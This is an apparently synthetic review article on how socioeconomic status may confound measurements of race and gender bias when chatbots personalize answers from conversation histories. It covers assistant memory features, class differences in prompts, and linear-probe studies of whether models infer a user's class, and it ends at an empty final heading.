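# Socioeconomic status as a hidden confounder in the conversation histories that personalize language model responses

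## Class, conversation histories and confounding: the background

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer a question using any other text they receive about the person asking. Suppose two users type the same question, "What salary should I ask for in a junior accounting job?" The first has just spent twenty messages planning a holiday with business-class flights and a choice of two five-star hotels. The second has been asking where to look for work and how to explain an eight-month gap on a CV. Neither has mentioned income, race or gender. The model receives those earlier messages along with the question, and it may suggest a higher salary to the first user than to the second.

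If it does, the model may be treating the traveller as well off, or the job seeker as having little room to bargain. The large sums in the holiday chat may also pull the next number upward without the model inferring anything about the user. Suppose the first user is white, the second is Black, and both are in the sample of a researcher who compares answers by race. The difference between their answers then counts towards a gap between racial groups. Some of it may come from class, or from the topics that people of different classes bring up, but a researcher who never asked about class cannot tell. The salary question is realistic. The Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark includes such questions, along with medical, legal, benefits and political ones, and the right answer to each should not depend on who asks.

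Personalization means any change in a model's answer that comes from information about the user, whether or not the user asked for the change. Examples include a vegetarian getting vegetarian recipes and a job seeker getting a lower salary figure. A conversation history is the earlier turns, past chats or stored memories that a model receives along with the current question. An outcome gap is the average difference between the answers two groups of users receive to the same question. "Class" here means socioeconomic status (SES).

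### How earlier text reaches the model

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next. For each reply, the software around it assembles a text that typically contains the company's instructions, some material about the user, the chat so far and the newest question. The model then continues that text. An assistant's "memory" is text that this software has inserted.

Conversation history reaches the model most simply through the current chat, since the model receives the earlier turns again with each new question. In the salary case, this route alone is enough. Memory settings do not prevent this. Google notes in its help page on personalization in Gemini that when a user turns personalization off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier part of that chat as context.

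Stored memories carry information from one chat to another. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of notes and added to it mainly when a user gave a strong hint such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through many past chats and writes up what looks useful without being asked. The 2026 version builds the whole memory on that process and shows the user a summary, which in OpenAI's sample covers work, hobbies, travel interests and community involvement. Anthropic moved in a similar direction. According to its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat instead of summarizing the chat afterwards. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini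 Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Gemini's summary sorts details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, which are much the same things a sociologist would ask about to determine someone's class.

Assistants can also search old chats and insert the passages that fit the question. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does this on paid plans when a user refers to an earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the response. A researcher who pastes a whole conversation before every test question may therefore give the model more context than a product would, at least when the conversation took place in an earlier chat.

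The last route is connected accounts. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail, depending on plan and region, and Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. An inbox may hold payslips, rent reminders and hotel bookings, which could be far more direct evidence of class than anything a person types into a chatbot.

How much of this happens without a user's doing anything differs by company and by route:

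- **Claude:** Anthropic switches memory on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and off by default for Team and Enterprise customers.
- **Gemini:** Memory of past chats is on by default in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes the same default there. Connected apps are off until the user opts in. They stayed off by default when Google opened the feature to free users in the United States, as reported in MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026).
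- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources when memory is on. It gives no single default for personal accounts, and the controls vary by plan and region.

The companies also differ in what they exclude. By default, Anthropic does not store topics such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, but it does store a user's "role, projects, and professional context". Its list of excluded topics does not name income or occupation, though it ends with "other similar areas", which could cover some financial details. Claude's stored memory can therefore include a person's job but not their race. Google does not make the same exclusions, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize answers. Google keeps chat activity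 for 18 months unless the user changes the setting.

OpenAI's examples show how such material changes an answer. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory proposed a tour of the main sights with meals at hawker centres, the city's cheap open-air food courts. With memory, it built the trip around wildlife photography, favoured restaurants that take reservations and made strong air conditioning the main requirement for a hotel, if the user could choose one. The stored preferences explain every change, since this user dislikes cramped seating and sleeps badly in the heat. No income figure appears, yet the second plan would probably cost more than the first. A model that tailors its answers to a person's tastes will often tailor them to the person's budget too, even if nobody intended it.

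Earlier text can also change a model's answers when it contains no information about the user. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 people, about 90 queries each, and compared five models with and without this history. The history made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. But random text from synthetic conversations, which contained no information about the user, also made some models more agreeable. So if a model answers differently with a history than without one, that does not show that it used information about the user. Testing this requires comparing histories that differ in content but match in length.

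### What socioeconomic status is and how researchers measure it

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, define SES as a person's or group's social and economic position. They follow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in treating this position as a product of economic, social and cultural capital: what people own, whom they know, and the knowledge and tastes that the people around them value. Income, education, occupation and wealth usually shape it but are "often insufficient to determine it". They surveyed people in the United Kingdom and the United States and used a Western model of lower, middle and upper classes, which would not fit a society organized by caste or clan.

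Researchers have to pick something they can ask about, and each choice leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Money coming in over a period, for a person or a household | Savings, property and debt; how many people live on the money; local prices; whether the year was typical |
| Education | Usually the highest qualification | Everything that happened after the person left education; differences between institutions and between generations |
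| Occupation | A job, or a group of similar jobs | Students, carers, retired and unemployed people; differences in pay and security under one job title |
| MacArthur ladder | The step, from one to ten, on which people place themselves relative to others | Whom they compare themselves with, and whether money, schooling or work decided the answer |

The gaps matter because the measures can rank ordinary people differently. A doctoral student on a small stipend ranks high on education and low on income. A plumber who owns a firm and a house may rank the other way round, and a retired teacher with no mortgage has a modest income but substantial wealth. Which of them counts as higher class depends on the research question. The choice of measure matters particularly for chatbots because schooling, work and money may show up in a conversation in different ways. For instance, schooling may show in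 a person's vocabulary, and money in what they plan to buy.

The ladder is practical because anyone can answer it, including people with no job or steady income. Bassignana and colleagues also argue that where people believe they stand has its own psychological effects, which makes it worth measuring alongside the external facts. In their survey of 1,000 people, they counted steps one to three as lower class, four to seven as middle and eight to ten as upper. This grouping is convenient but rough, since it separates steps three and four but puts four and seven together. Middle positions dominated their first large round of 501 participants, so they recruited 380 more from the two ends, and the sample therefore does not mirror the population. They also recorded education, the participants' and their parents' occupations, whether people own or rent their home, and hobbies, which lets other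 researchers check whether a pattern holds under more than one measure.

### Confounder, mediator and proxy

A confounder is a variable related to both the groups a researcher compares and the outcome, so leaving it out distorts the comparison. Suppose one hospital has a higher death rate than another. It may take sicker patients. How ill patients are on arrival would then be related to both which hospital they go to and whether they survive, and anyone who compared only the raw death rates could mistake the effect of illness for worse care. Confounding can also hide a real difference. If the worse hospital took the easier cases, the two might look equally good.

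A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. If a school moves its first lesson from eight o'clock to nine and pupils' marks improve because they sleep longer, sleep is the mediator. A researcher who compared only pupils who slept the same number of hours would find little benefit from the later start, because the comparison leaves out the gains from extra sleep, and might wrongly conclude that the change did nothing.

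A proxy is a feature used in place of another because the two are correlated. A car insurer cannot watch its customers drive, so it uses age as a proxy for how safely they drive and charges young drivers more, since on average they crash more often. The proxy is imperfect, because careful young drivers are charged more too.

Conversation topics can act as proxies for class. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, travel was among the topics associated with higher status, so a chat about hotels gives some evidence of the user's class, though plenty of people on low incomes plan trips. A model can respond to the mention of hotels without inferring the user's class, and its answers would still differ between classes on average.

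Class is harder to classify. In a comparison of Black and white users, it can be an imbalance between the two groups that the researcher failed to notice, like the sicker patients in the hospital example. But if discrimination has lowered one group's incomes, class is also one of the ways race affects people's lives. Holding it fixed then removes part of what the researcher may want to measure, as in the example of the pupils' sleep. Whether to adjust for class therefore depends on the research question. A later section sets out the stricter causal definition of a confounder, which is meant to settle such cases.

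### The concern as Weeber and colleagues stated it

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) raise the concern about class in conversation histories in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, which compares six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to a model. These signals, which they call cues, include names, explicit statements of identity and conversation histories. They consider histories written by real people the most realistic of the six, because every question after the first message in a chat comes with some history, whereas few users announce their race before asking for advice.

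A real conversation can reflect much about its author besides the attribute being studied, whereas adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" changes only one thing. Weeber and colleagues took their human conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and people in 75 countries. Contributors reported their own demographics, but the dataset has no direct measure of class. When the researchers picked conversations to represent one attribute, they controlled for the other two and left out conversations that mentioned demographics explicitly. Under the heading "Confounding Factors", they name SES as a possible influence on a user's history, citing the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, and they name dialect and the content of the conversations as further influences they did not control for.

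They think these influences only strengthen their main advice, which is that researchers should not base claims about bias on a single cue. The reasoning supports that advice, since testing several cues is sensible if each brings in different influences. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular gap between Black and white users is about race. Without a measure of class, nobody can say whether adjusting for it would shrink that gap, remove it or make it larger. The passage describes a limitation and reports no finding about class.

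To test this concern, we first need to know whether class shows in what people ask chatbots and how they write and, if so, whether a model can detect it. We also need to know whether the answers change when the context signals wealth or poverty, and how large the gaps are after real conversations. We can then ask how much of a race or gender gap an unmeasured class difference could produce, which study designs could separate the effect of class from that of race or gender, and what the makers of assistants could do about it.

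No published study appears to have both measured users' class and recorded the answers that models give after those same users' real conversations. Bassignana and colleagues collected data on users' class and their prompts but did not study how answers change with a user's history. Weeber and colleagues did study the answers, but without data on class. Strong evidence for one step between class and answers does not establish the others. A model might easily detect class but not use it when suggesting a salary, or it might fail to detect class and still suggest different figures because one user had been talking about hotels.

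## How class shows in what people ask chatbots and how they write

### Class and language before chatbots

Sociolinguists were measuring links between class and speech long before people used chatbots. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) describes one of the first such studies, which William Labov did in New York department stores in the early 1960s. Labov had noticed that New Yorkers of higher status tended to pronounce the "r" after a vowel, while speakers of the traditional local dialect dropped it. He asked clerks in several stores for goods that he knew were on the fourth floor, and counted the r's they dropped in their answers. Clerks in the more prestigious stores dropped fewer. Labov used the store as a proxy for class and did not ask the clerks about their income or schooling.

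In 1960 the British sociologist Basil Bernstein argued that middle-class parents encourage their children to use language for abstract thinking, while language in working-class families stays closer to concrete things and descriptions. This difference could carry over to typed text, even though accents do not. Cercas Curry and colleagues also credit him with showing that working-class children had smaller vocabularies than other children with the same general IQ.

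Many readers took Bernstein to mean that working-class children had a poorer language that held back their thinking. Bernstein rejected this "deficit" reading, saying that he was describing how people use language in different settings, not what they are capable of saying. Other critics of the reading objected that language tests mostly measure how children react to being tested. Labov gave the best-known example, from his work with Black children in Harlem. A boy who had answered an adult interviewer in single words talked freely once the interviewer sat on the floor, handed out crisps and invited the boy's best friend. Labov also argued that wordy, abstract middle-class speech is often vaguer than plain speech and no better reasoned. Later sociolinguists have looked more at how people use differences in speech to create an identity.

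People of different classes may still write to chatbots differently, but studies of children or shop clerks are not enough to show this, because the same person may write differently to a teacher, a friend and a machine.

### What people in the AI Gap survey asked

Bassignana and colleagues collected real prompts for *The AI Gap*, the survey from the last section. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and asked for each person's last ten chatbot requests, preferably pasted from the chat itself. People who used chatbots daily or almost daily had to give at least five, and participants earned a bonus for each extra prompt. The 1,000 participants supplied 6,482 prompts. The researchers then compared the lower, middle and upper groups, formed from people's places on the ladder.

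People in the upper group used chatbots more often, but knowing how often someone uses a chatbot would help only a little in guessing their class. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is about 0.18, calculated from the figures published by Bassignana and colleagues. They call the association strong, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a low p-value in a large sample can go with a modest difference.

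The middle and upper groups also reported more chatbot use for work, school and learning, and for writing, proofreading, summarizing, coding, mathematics and data analysis. The lower group reported more use for entertainment, brainstorming, general conversation and general-knowledge questions. Devices may partly explain this, since editing a long document on a phone is unpleasant. Daily smartphone access was about equally common in all three groups, but daily access to a laptop or tablet was more common in the middle and upper groups. All these differences were statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because participants could tick several answers and the tests counted ticks instead of people.

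Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 in the upper, and only the difference between lower and upper was statistically significant. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that people of higher status need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but several measures of vocabulary diversity in their data showed no significant difference between the groups. Other explanations seem just as likely. A few people who paste in long texts can raise an average considerably, and describing a personal problem takes more words than asking which wine to buy.

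To test Bernstein's idea, the researchers looked up the words of each prompt in a published list of 40,000 English words that volunteers had rated from one (abstract) to five (concrete). The averages were 2.66 for the lower group, 2.63 for the middle and 2.57 for the upper. The upper group's words were significantly less concrete than those of the other two, as Bernstein would have predicted, but the 0.09-point gap between upper and lower is too small for a reader to notice in a single message. It may also have little to do with habits of thought, because a question about leftover pork requires concrete words whoever asks it.

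Greetings are poor evidence of a user's class. According to the paper's abstract, people of lower status more often treat chatbots like people, with words such as "hello" and "thank you". Greetings and polite words did appear in more prompts from the lower group (6.3%) than from the middle (5.1%) or upper (4.3%), but these differences were not statistically significant. Neither were the differences in jargon or in metaphorical verbs, such as asking a chatbot to "write" a text instead of "generate" one. A search for individual words typical of one class also found no significant differences.

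### The same subjects, asked about differently

Bassignana and colleagues also grouped the prompts by meaning. They used software that converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings, and then found clusters among the lists. GPT-4o wrote a short label for each cluster, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

People in all three groups asked about translation, mental health, medical problems and editing text. Some clusters were distinctive of the upper group, including travel destinations, inclusivity and good communication at work. On money, jobs and food, all three groups asked questions, but often different ones. These are some of the prompts, with the original spelling:

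| Subject | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "What is the cheapest place to live in the US?" | "How do I start a successful small business?" | "when should I buy a house" |
| Jobs | "Write me a covering letter for a restauraunt job" | "Please write a covering letter to an employer which summarises my skills." | "Create a cover letter for a new role as a communication manager" |
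| Food | "give me new recipes" | "What are some creative uses for left-over rice?" | "What wine with red tuna belly" |

The job prompts are perhaps the most telling, because all three people want a covering letter but the first and last want it for different kinds of job. In the money cluster, people in the lower group asked how to reduce debt and people in the upper group asked how long to invest for.

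The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a pattern and did not test whether the topics differ significantly between the groups. Many prompts could have come from any group. One person in the middle group listed their monthly income and spending and asked how to save, and one in the upper group asked for healthy meals for a family of three. It is probably possible to infer something about a person's finances from a history full of questions about debt, but usually not from a single question about dinner.

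### How much one prompt gives away

Bassignana and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess a person's class from only the words in a prompt, ignoring their order. Its macro-F1 score was 39.25 out of 100, against 25.02 for a baseline that always answers "middle".

F1 combines precision and recall for each class. For the upper class, precision is the share of prompts the classifier labels "upper" that came from the upper group, and recall is the share of the upper group's prompts that it labels "upper". F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three classes, with each class counting equally however many prompts it has.

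The baseline's macro-F1 of 25.02 implies that about 60% of the test prompts came from the middle group. A program that labels every prompt "middle" scores zero for the lower and upper groups, so its F1 for the middle group must be three times 25.02, or about 75. Its recall for that group is perfect, so its precision, which equals the middle group's share of the prompts, must be about 60%. The program would therefore give the right class about 60% of the time while ignoring every word. Its macro-F1 is low only because it never assigns a prompt to the other two groups.

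Random guessing is a more demanding comparison. A program that guesses at random, but gives each class as often as it occurs, would score about 33 on average, roughly six points below the word-based classifier. The classifier probably did best on the middle group, which supplied most of the prompts, and if so, its scores for the lower and upper groups were below 39. The result is good evidence that prompts carry some information about class, but such a classifier is too inaccurate to determine a particular person's class.

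The score could understate or overstate how much people's prompts reveal about their class. It could be too low because a conversation history contains many messages, and weak hints can add up. A large language model can also draw inferences from a request for a restaurant job that a word counter cannot, and the next section covers how well such models do. The score could be too high because the researchers describe splitting the prompts at random into training and test sets, but do not mention keeping each person's prompts together. If they did not, the classifier may have gained points by recognizing individuals, such as someone who asked six questions about the same dissertation.

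### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Larger surveys confirm that chatbot use varies with income and education, though they cannot show what people write. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Chatbots were used by 41% of people with lower family incomes, 49% with middle incomes and 66% with upper incomes. The difference between Black adults (49%) and white adults (46%) was much smaller and within the margin of error. Asian adults had a higher rate, at 70%.

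In the European Union, the gap by education is similar in size. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that in 2025, 49% of people with a high level of formal education had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or none. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of browsing on home computers, finds that higher-income households have generally adopted ChatGPT at higher rates, though the rate does not rise at every step up in income. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that Korean workers' use of AI at work increases with both education and income.

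The choice of chatbot also depends on income. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked Americans in March and April 2026 which services they had used in the past week. About half of American adults live in households with an income of $100,000 or more. Adults in these households made up 60% of ChatGPT's weekly users, 80% of Claude's and only 37% of Meta AI's. The figure for Claude comes from just 201 users, but the low end of its confidence interval is 75%. A researcher who collects conversations from Claude users will therefore get a very different mix of incomes from one who collects them from Meta AI users.

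What people use chatbots for also varies with education. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professional jobs. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, work accounted for 37% of messages from users with less than a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with a bachelor's degree and 48% from those with graduate education. Adjusting for users' other characteristics roughly halves these differences, so schooling explains only part of them.

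These patterns affect any study that uses real histories. At least in the United States, only a minority of people with low incomes use chatbots, and those who do may be younger or more comfortable with technology than the rest. Class may also affect how long a history is, because frequent users build up longer ones. As the previous section described, earlier text can change a model's answers even if it contains no information about the user.

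### Topic, framing and style

Class can enter a conversation through topic, framing and style. Topic is what someone asks about, such as travel or debt. Framing is what they want to know about it and what they take for granted. Two people may both ask about money, one to pay off a loan and the other to choose an investment. Style is how they write whatever the subject, for instance in long or short words, and with many pronouns or few. If an editor rewrote a request for a restaurant covering letter in correct, formal English, the style would change, but it would still be a request for help getting a restaurant job.

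The distinction matters because researchers can hold one of these fixed and let the others vary. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines how the topic of a conversation can stand in for facts about the user. The line between topic and framing depends on how finely one sorts the conversations. The paper counts 22 topics in PRISM and 560 in the Community Alignment Dataset, a public collection of conversations whose English part comes from users in India and the United States. Paying off a loan and choosing a fund may both fall under money in a list of 22 topics, but they could easily be separate topics in a list of 560. A researcher who compares only conversations on the same topic may therefore remove much more of the class difference in one dataset than in the other.

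Evidence on style is harder to interpret, because style and topic tend to go together. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 94 features of language in lower-status and upper-status texts, using 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube video captions. They looked for communities and videos about poverty, frugality and benefits to represent lower status, and about hobbies such as golf and sailing to represent upper status. On Reddit, 31 features differed significantly. Posts from the upper-status communities were shorter and more abstract and used longer words, while those from the lower-status communities had more pronouns, verbs and adverbs, which linguists associate with informal writing. Some of the differences were very small. For example, the average scores on a standard readability formula,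 which estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text, were 7.2 and 7.0.

The Reddit study's findings on length and concreteness match those from the prompts in *The AI Gap*, but they may partly reflect topic because the study inferred class from what people were discussing. Someone asking for help with an unpaid bill has more reason to write "I" and "my" than someone comparing sailing boats, whatever their income. The researchers treat features such as register and sentence structure as unaffected by subject matter, which seems too optimistic. To exclude onlookers, they kept only Reddit users who had posted or commented at least ten times across at least three of the communities on their list. A well-paid person who enjoys saving money could still meet those criteria and be classed as lower status.

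Style can exist apart from topic, at least for individuals. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, trained a model to judge whether the same person had written two short texts. They used Amazon reviews by people who had reviewed at least two kinds of product, so many of the pairs differed in subject. Their best model was right 82.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they hid the content words and left only punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", a retrained version did almost as well. On Reddit posts, where each person's texts came from different forums, the best model was right 73.0% of the time.

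This concerns individual style, or idiolect, whereas class would show in a sociolect, the style that members of a group share. A model could recognize a user's writing anywhere and still be unable to identify that user's class. To separate class-related style from topic, researchers could ask people of different classes to write the same request in their own words. Neither the prompts in *The AI Gap* nor the Reddit posts allow that comparison.

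### How far the findings travel

People who answer surveys on Prolific are not a random sample of the public. Bassignana and colleagues expect them to come mostly from the lower and middle classes and to be more familiar with technology than average, and they think class differences would be larger in the population as a whole. They may be right, but the upper group is a particular worry because people who place themselves near the top of the ladder and take surveys for about £9 an hour may have little in common with other well-off people. The researchers also warn that some participants may have had a chatbot invent their ten prompts. The bonus for extra prompts gave people a reason to do this, perhaps especially those who needed the money.

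The survey asked people to place themselves on the ladder "in terms of wealth", so the three groups reflect how rich people feel more than their schooling or occupation. Most people compare themselves with their friends and neighbours and place themselves somewhere in the middle. If the resulting errors are random, they make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are. But if confident people both place themselves higher and write shorter, blunter requests, some of the apparent effect of class is an effect of confidence.

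Bassignana and colleagues compared the three classes without adjusting for age, gender or country. Their survey prompted others to look for the same kind of weakness in studies of race and gender. Age alone could matter a great deal, since in the Pew survey 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and only 23% of those aged 65 or over. If the upper group in *The AI Gap* was younger, or more American, age or country may explain some of its habits. The dataset records these characteristics, so other researchers could check.

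The results may also vary by country. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compares people with high and low levels of education in 16 European countries. In Portugal, 63.4% of people with high education and 14.6% of those with low education used generative AI in 2025. In Latvia, the figures were 46.9% and 42.4%. One likely reason is that the survey covers everyone from 16 to 74 and classes people by the education they have completed so far, so the group with "low" education includes teenagers who are still at school and use AI for homework. In Latvia, that group used AI more than the population as a whole. The relationship between income and use also varies. Using Eurostat's data, Euronews (2026) reported that the richest households were the main users in 22 EU countries, but that the poorest households reported the most use in Belgium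 and Slovakia.

People may also want different things from AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites research in which people in lower-income regions more often pictured AI as a tool for learning and starting a business, while those in wealthier countries more often pictured using it to manage their lives and change themselves. In the American and British survey, however, learning was more typical of the middle and upper groups. A request for help with studying might therefore be much weaker evidence of higher status in Lagos than in Manchester.

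This complicates research that uses PRISM, such as the study by Weeber and colleagues, because PRISM's contributors come from 75 countries. Class probably shows in their conversations too, but researchers can't simply use the signs found among British and American users, such as questions about travel or short prompts, to sort PRISM's contributors by class.

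## Whether models can tell a user's class from a conversation

A classifier that only counts words can predict a person's class from one prompt slightly better than chance. Large language models are trained on far more text, so they might do much better. Researchers can test this by asking a model what class a user belongs to, but it may not answer, and its answer may not match what affects its other replies. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activations, usually with a linear probe.

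### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether these numbers contain specific information, such as the user's class.

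To train one, a researcher needs conversations labelled with the user's class. The researcher runs each conversation through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually those of the last token, because they can reflect everything that came before. The probe has one weight for each of the 5,120 numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

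p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not just memorize the examples. Training does not change the language model. For three classes, the researcher trains three probes (lower or not, middle or not, upper or not) and picks the class with the highest probability. The researcher judges the probes by their accuracy on conversations not used in training.

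A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. To help test whether it does, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change. The score may also reflect words in the text that reveal the label, rather than anything the model inferred. To help check for this, researchers can train a similar classifier on the text alone and compare the scores.

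### Probes on role-played conversations

The best-known probes for class come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show chatbot users what a model had inferred about them. They found no suitable collection of real chats labelled with users' characteristics, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations with imaginary users. Each prompt named one characteristic for the conversation to reflect. This produced 3,000 conversations with lower-, middle- or upper-class users and 4,500 with users of different levels of education. When GPT-4 classified the imaginary users by class, it agreed with the assigned label 95% of the time.

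Chen and colleagues added "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is" after the last message and trained probes to predict the user's class from the activations at the end of that sentence. The best of these "reading probes" for class was right for 97% of the test conversations, and the one for education was right for 96%. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. They also trained "control probes" on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence, and these reached 95% for class and 93% for education. Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

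They then pushed Llama-2-Chat's activations towards high or low status while it answered 30 questions whose answers might depend on class. To do this, they added the control probe's weights, multiplied by eight, to the activations in ten of the model's layers. GPT-4 compared the two answers to each question and matched them to the right class 97% of the time. In one case, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low status its answer was that there were no direct flights. A participant who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and then set the class to "low" got an eight-day itinerary.

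These results are good evidence that the direction found by the probe affects what Llama-2-Chat writes, but weaker evidence that the model infers its users' class in ordinary use, because the push may have moved the activations further than a normal conversation would. The direction may also represent something other than class. If the imaginary lower-class users mostly talked about saving money, it may represent cheapness in general, and a push towards cheapness would also make a model leave out expensive flights.

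Chen and colleagues tried the system on 19 real people. After six turns, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants about their class, so they could not check the system's guesses about it. All 19 participants had a university degree, so a probe that always output "college and beyond" would have been right about education every time.

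In a later paper, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported similar directions for class and education in several other open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Their causal analysis again suggested that the directions affect the answers. They also warned that the measurement is easy to get wrong, because cues to a user's identity come mixed with confounding variables.

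### How far wording alone gets

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, put the probes from the dashboard study through the text-only check. Garg trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations without using a language model at all. It received only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with common ones counting for less. These are the accuracies:

| Characteristic | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
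|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The reading probes did about as well as the word counts, and their scores were all within the margin of error of the wording-only score. The control probes all did slightly worse than the word counts.

Garg calls the wording-only score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and proposes judging a probe by how much of the gap between them it covers:

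share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For class, with a ceiling of 1, the rounded figures give (0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96), or 0.25. Garg's more exact figures give 0.14. Rounding changes the result this much because the gap is so small, so Garg relies on comparing the accuracies directly instead.

A classifier that received only the imaginary users' messages still scored 0.95, so the signs of class were in what those users wrote. Some of these signs were habits of the model that invented the conversation. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.97 for class, but one trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's scored 0.90. Class may well be easier to read from the later layers than from the early ones, but even the best layer gave no clear advantage over counting words, which weakens the argument from layers.

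Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' class. If an imaginary user mentions a yacht, a program that only counts words and a model with a detailed representation of wealthy people will both answer "upper", so their scores cannot be used to distinguish them. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out such a representation. The re-analysis also does not explain why changing the activations changed the answers.

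In a better test, the words a probe learned in training would not help it on the test data. Garg cites work on whether models represent truth, in which researchers trained probes on true and false statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a classifier trained on wording did no better than chance. To test for class this way, one could train a probe on conversations about housing and test it on conversations about food.

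### Stereotypes and single words

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, came closer to such a test. They objected that the imaginary users' characteristics in the dashboard study showed mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote the conversations. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates to control what each user revealed. They trained their probes only on introductions, in which the user either stated a characteristic or gave no information. Then they tested whether six rounds of stereotyped questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character changed the probes' readings.

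The introductions and the later questions share few telling words, so a word counter trained on the introductions would have had little evidence to use. Even so, stereotypes changed the probes' predictions for many groups, most clearly for gender and race. After stereotypically Asian topics, for example, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. The association between those topics and the group must therefore have come from the model.

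The study included high and low socioeconomic status. Six rounds after a class was stated, all three models still gave it a higher probability than the other class in at least 99% of conversations. However, one of the cues for low status was a user whose friends joke about "me being lazy", which is a prejudice about poor people and not evidence of income. Responding to that cue would show that a model had learned the prejudice, not that it could recognize class.

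When the user asked directly, for instance "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even where the probe readings had shifted. A model's failure to state a user's class is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't inferred one. The probes are also imperfect, as their readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations that gave no hint of the user's age.

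A smaller experiment from 2026 applied probes like those from the dashboard study to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to test which wording affects the reading for class. The experimenter changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages, producing 520 pairs. The reading responded most to personal facts, words about price, and slang. Adding a budget or luxury word changed the predicted class in 27% of pairs. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed it in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. Adding a single emoji changed it in 25% of pairs, while switching to British spelling had almost no effect.

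Three other models showed a similar overall pattern. But 26 pairs are too few to say much about luxury and budget words, and the difference between the two kinds of words may only mean that neutral messages already read as closer to upper class than to lower class. The gender probe in the same experiment also gives reason to doubt what such probes measure, because it rated a message with "My husband and I" as slightly more likely than a neutral question to come from a man.

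### What happens with real conversations

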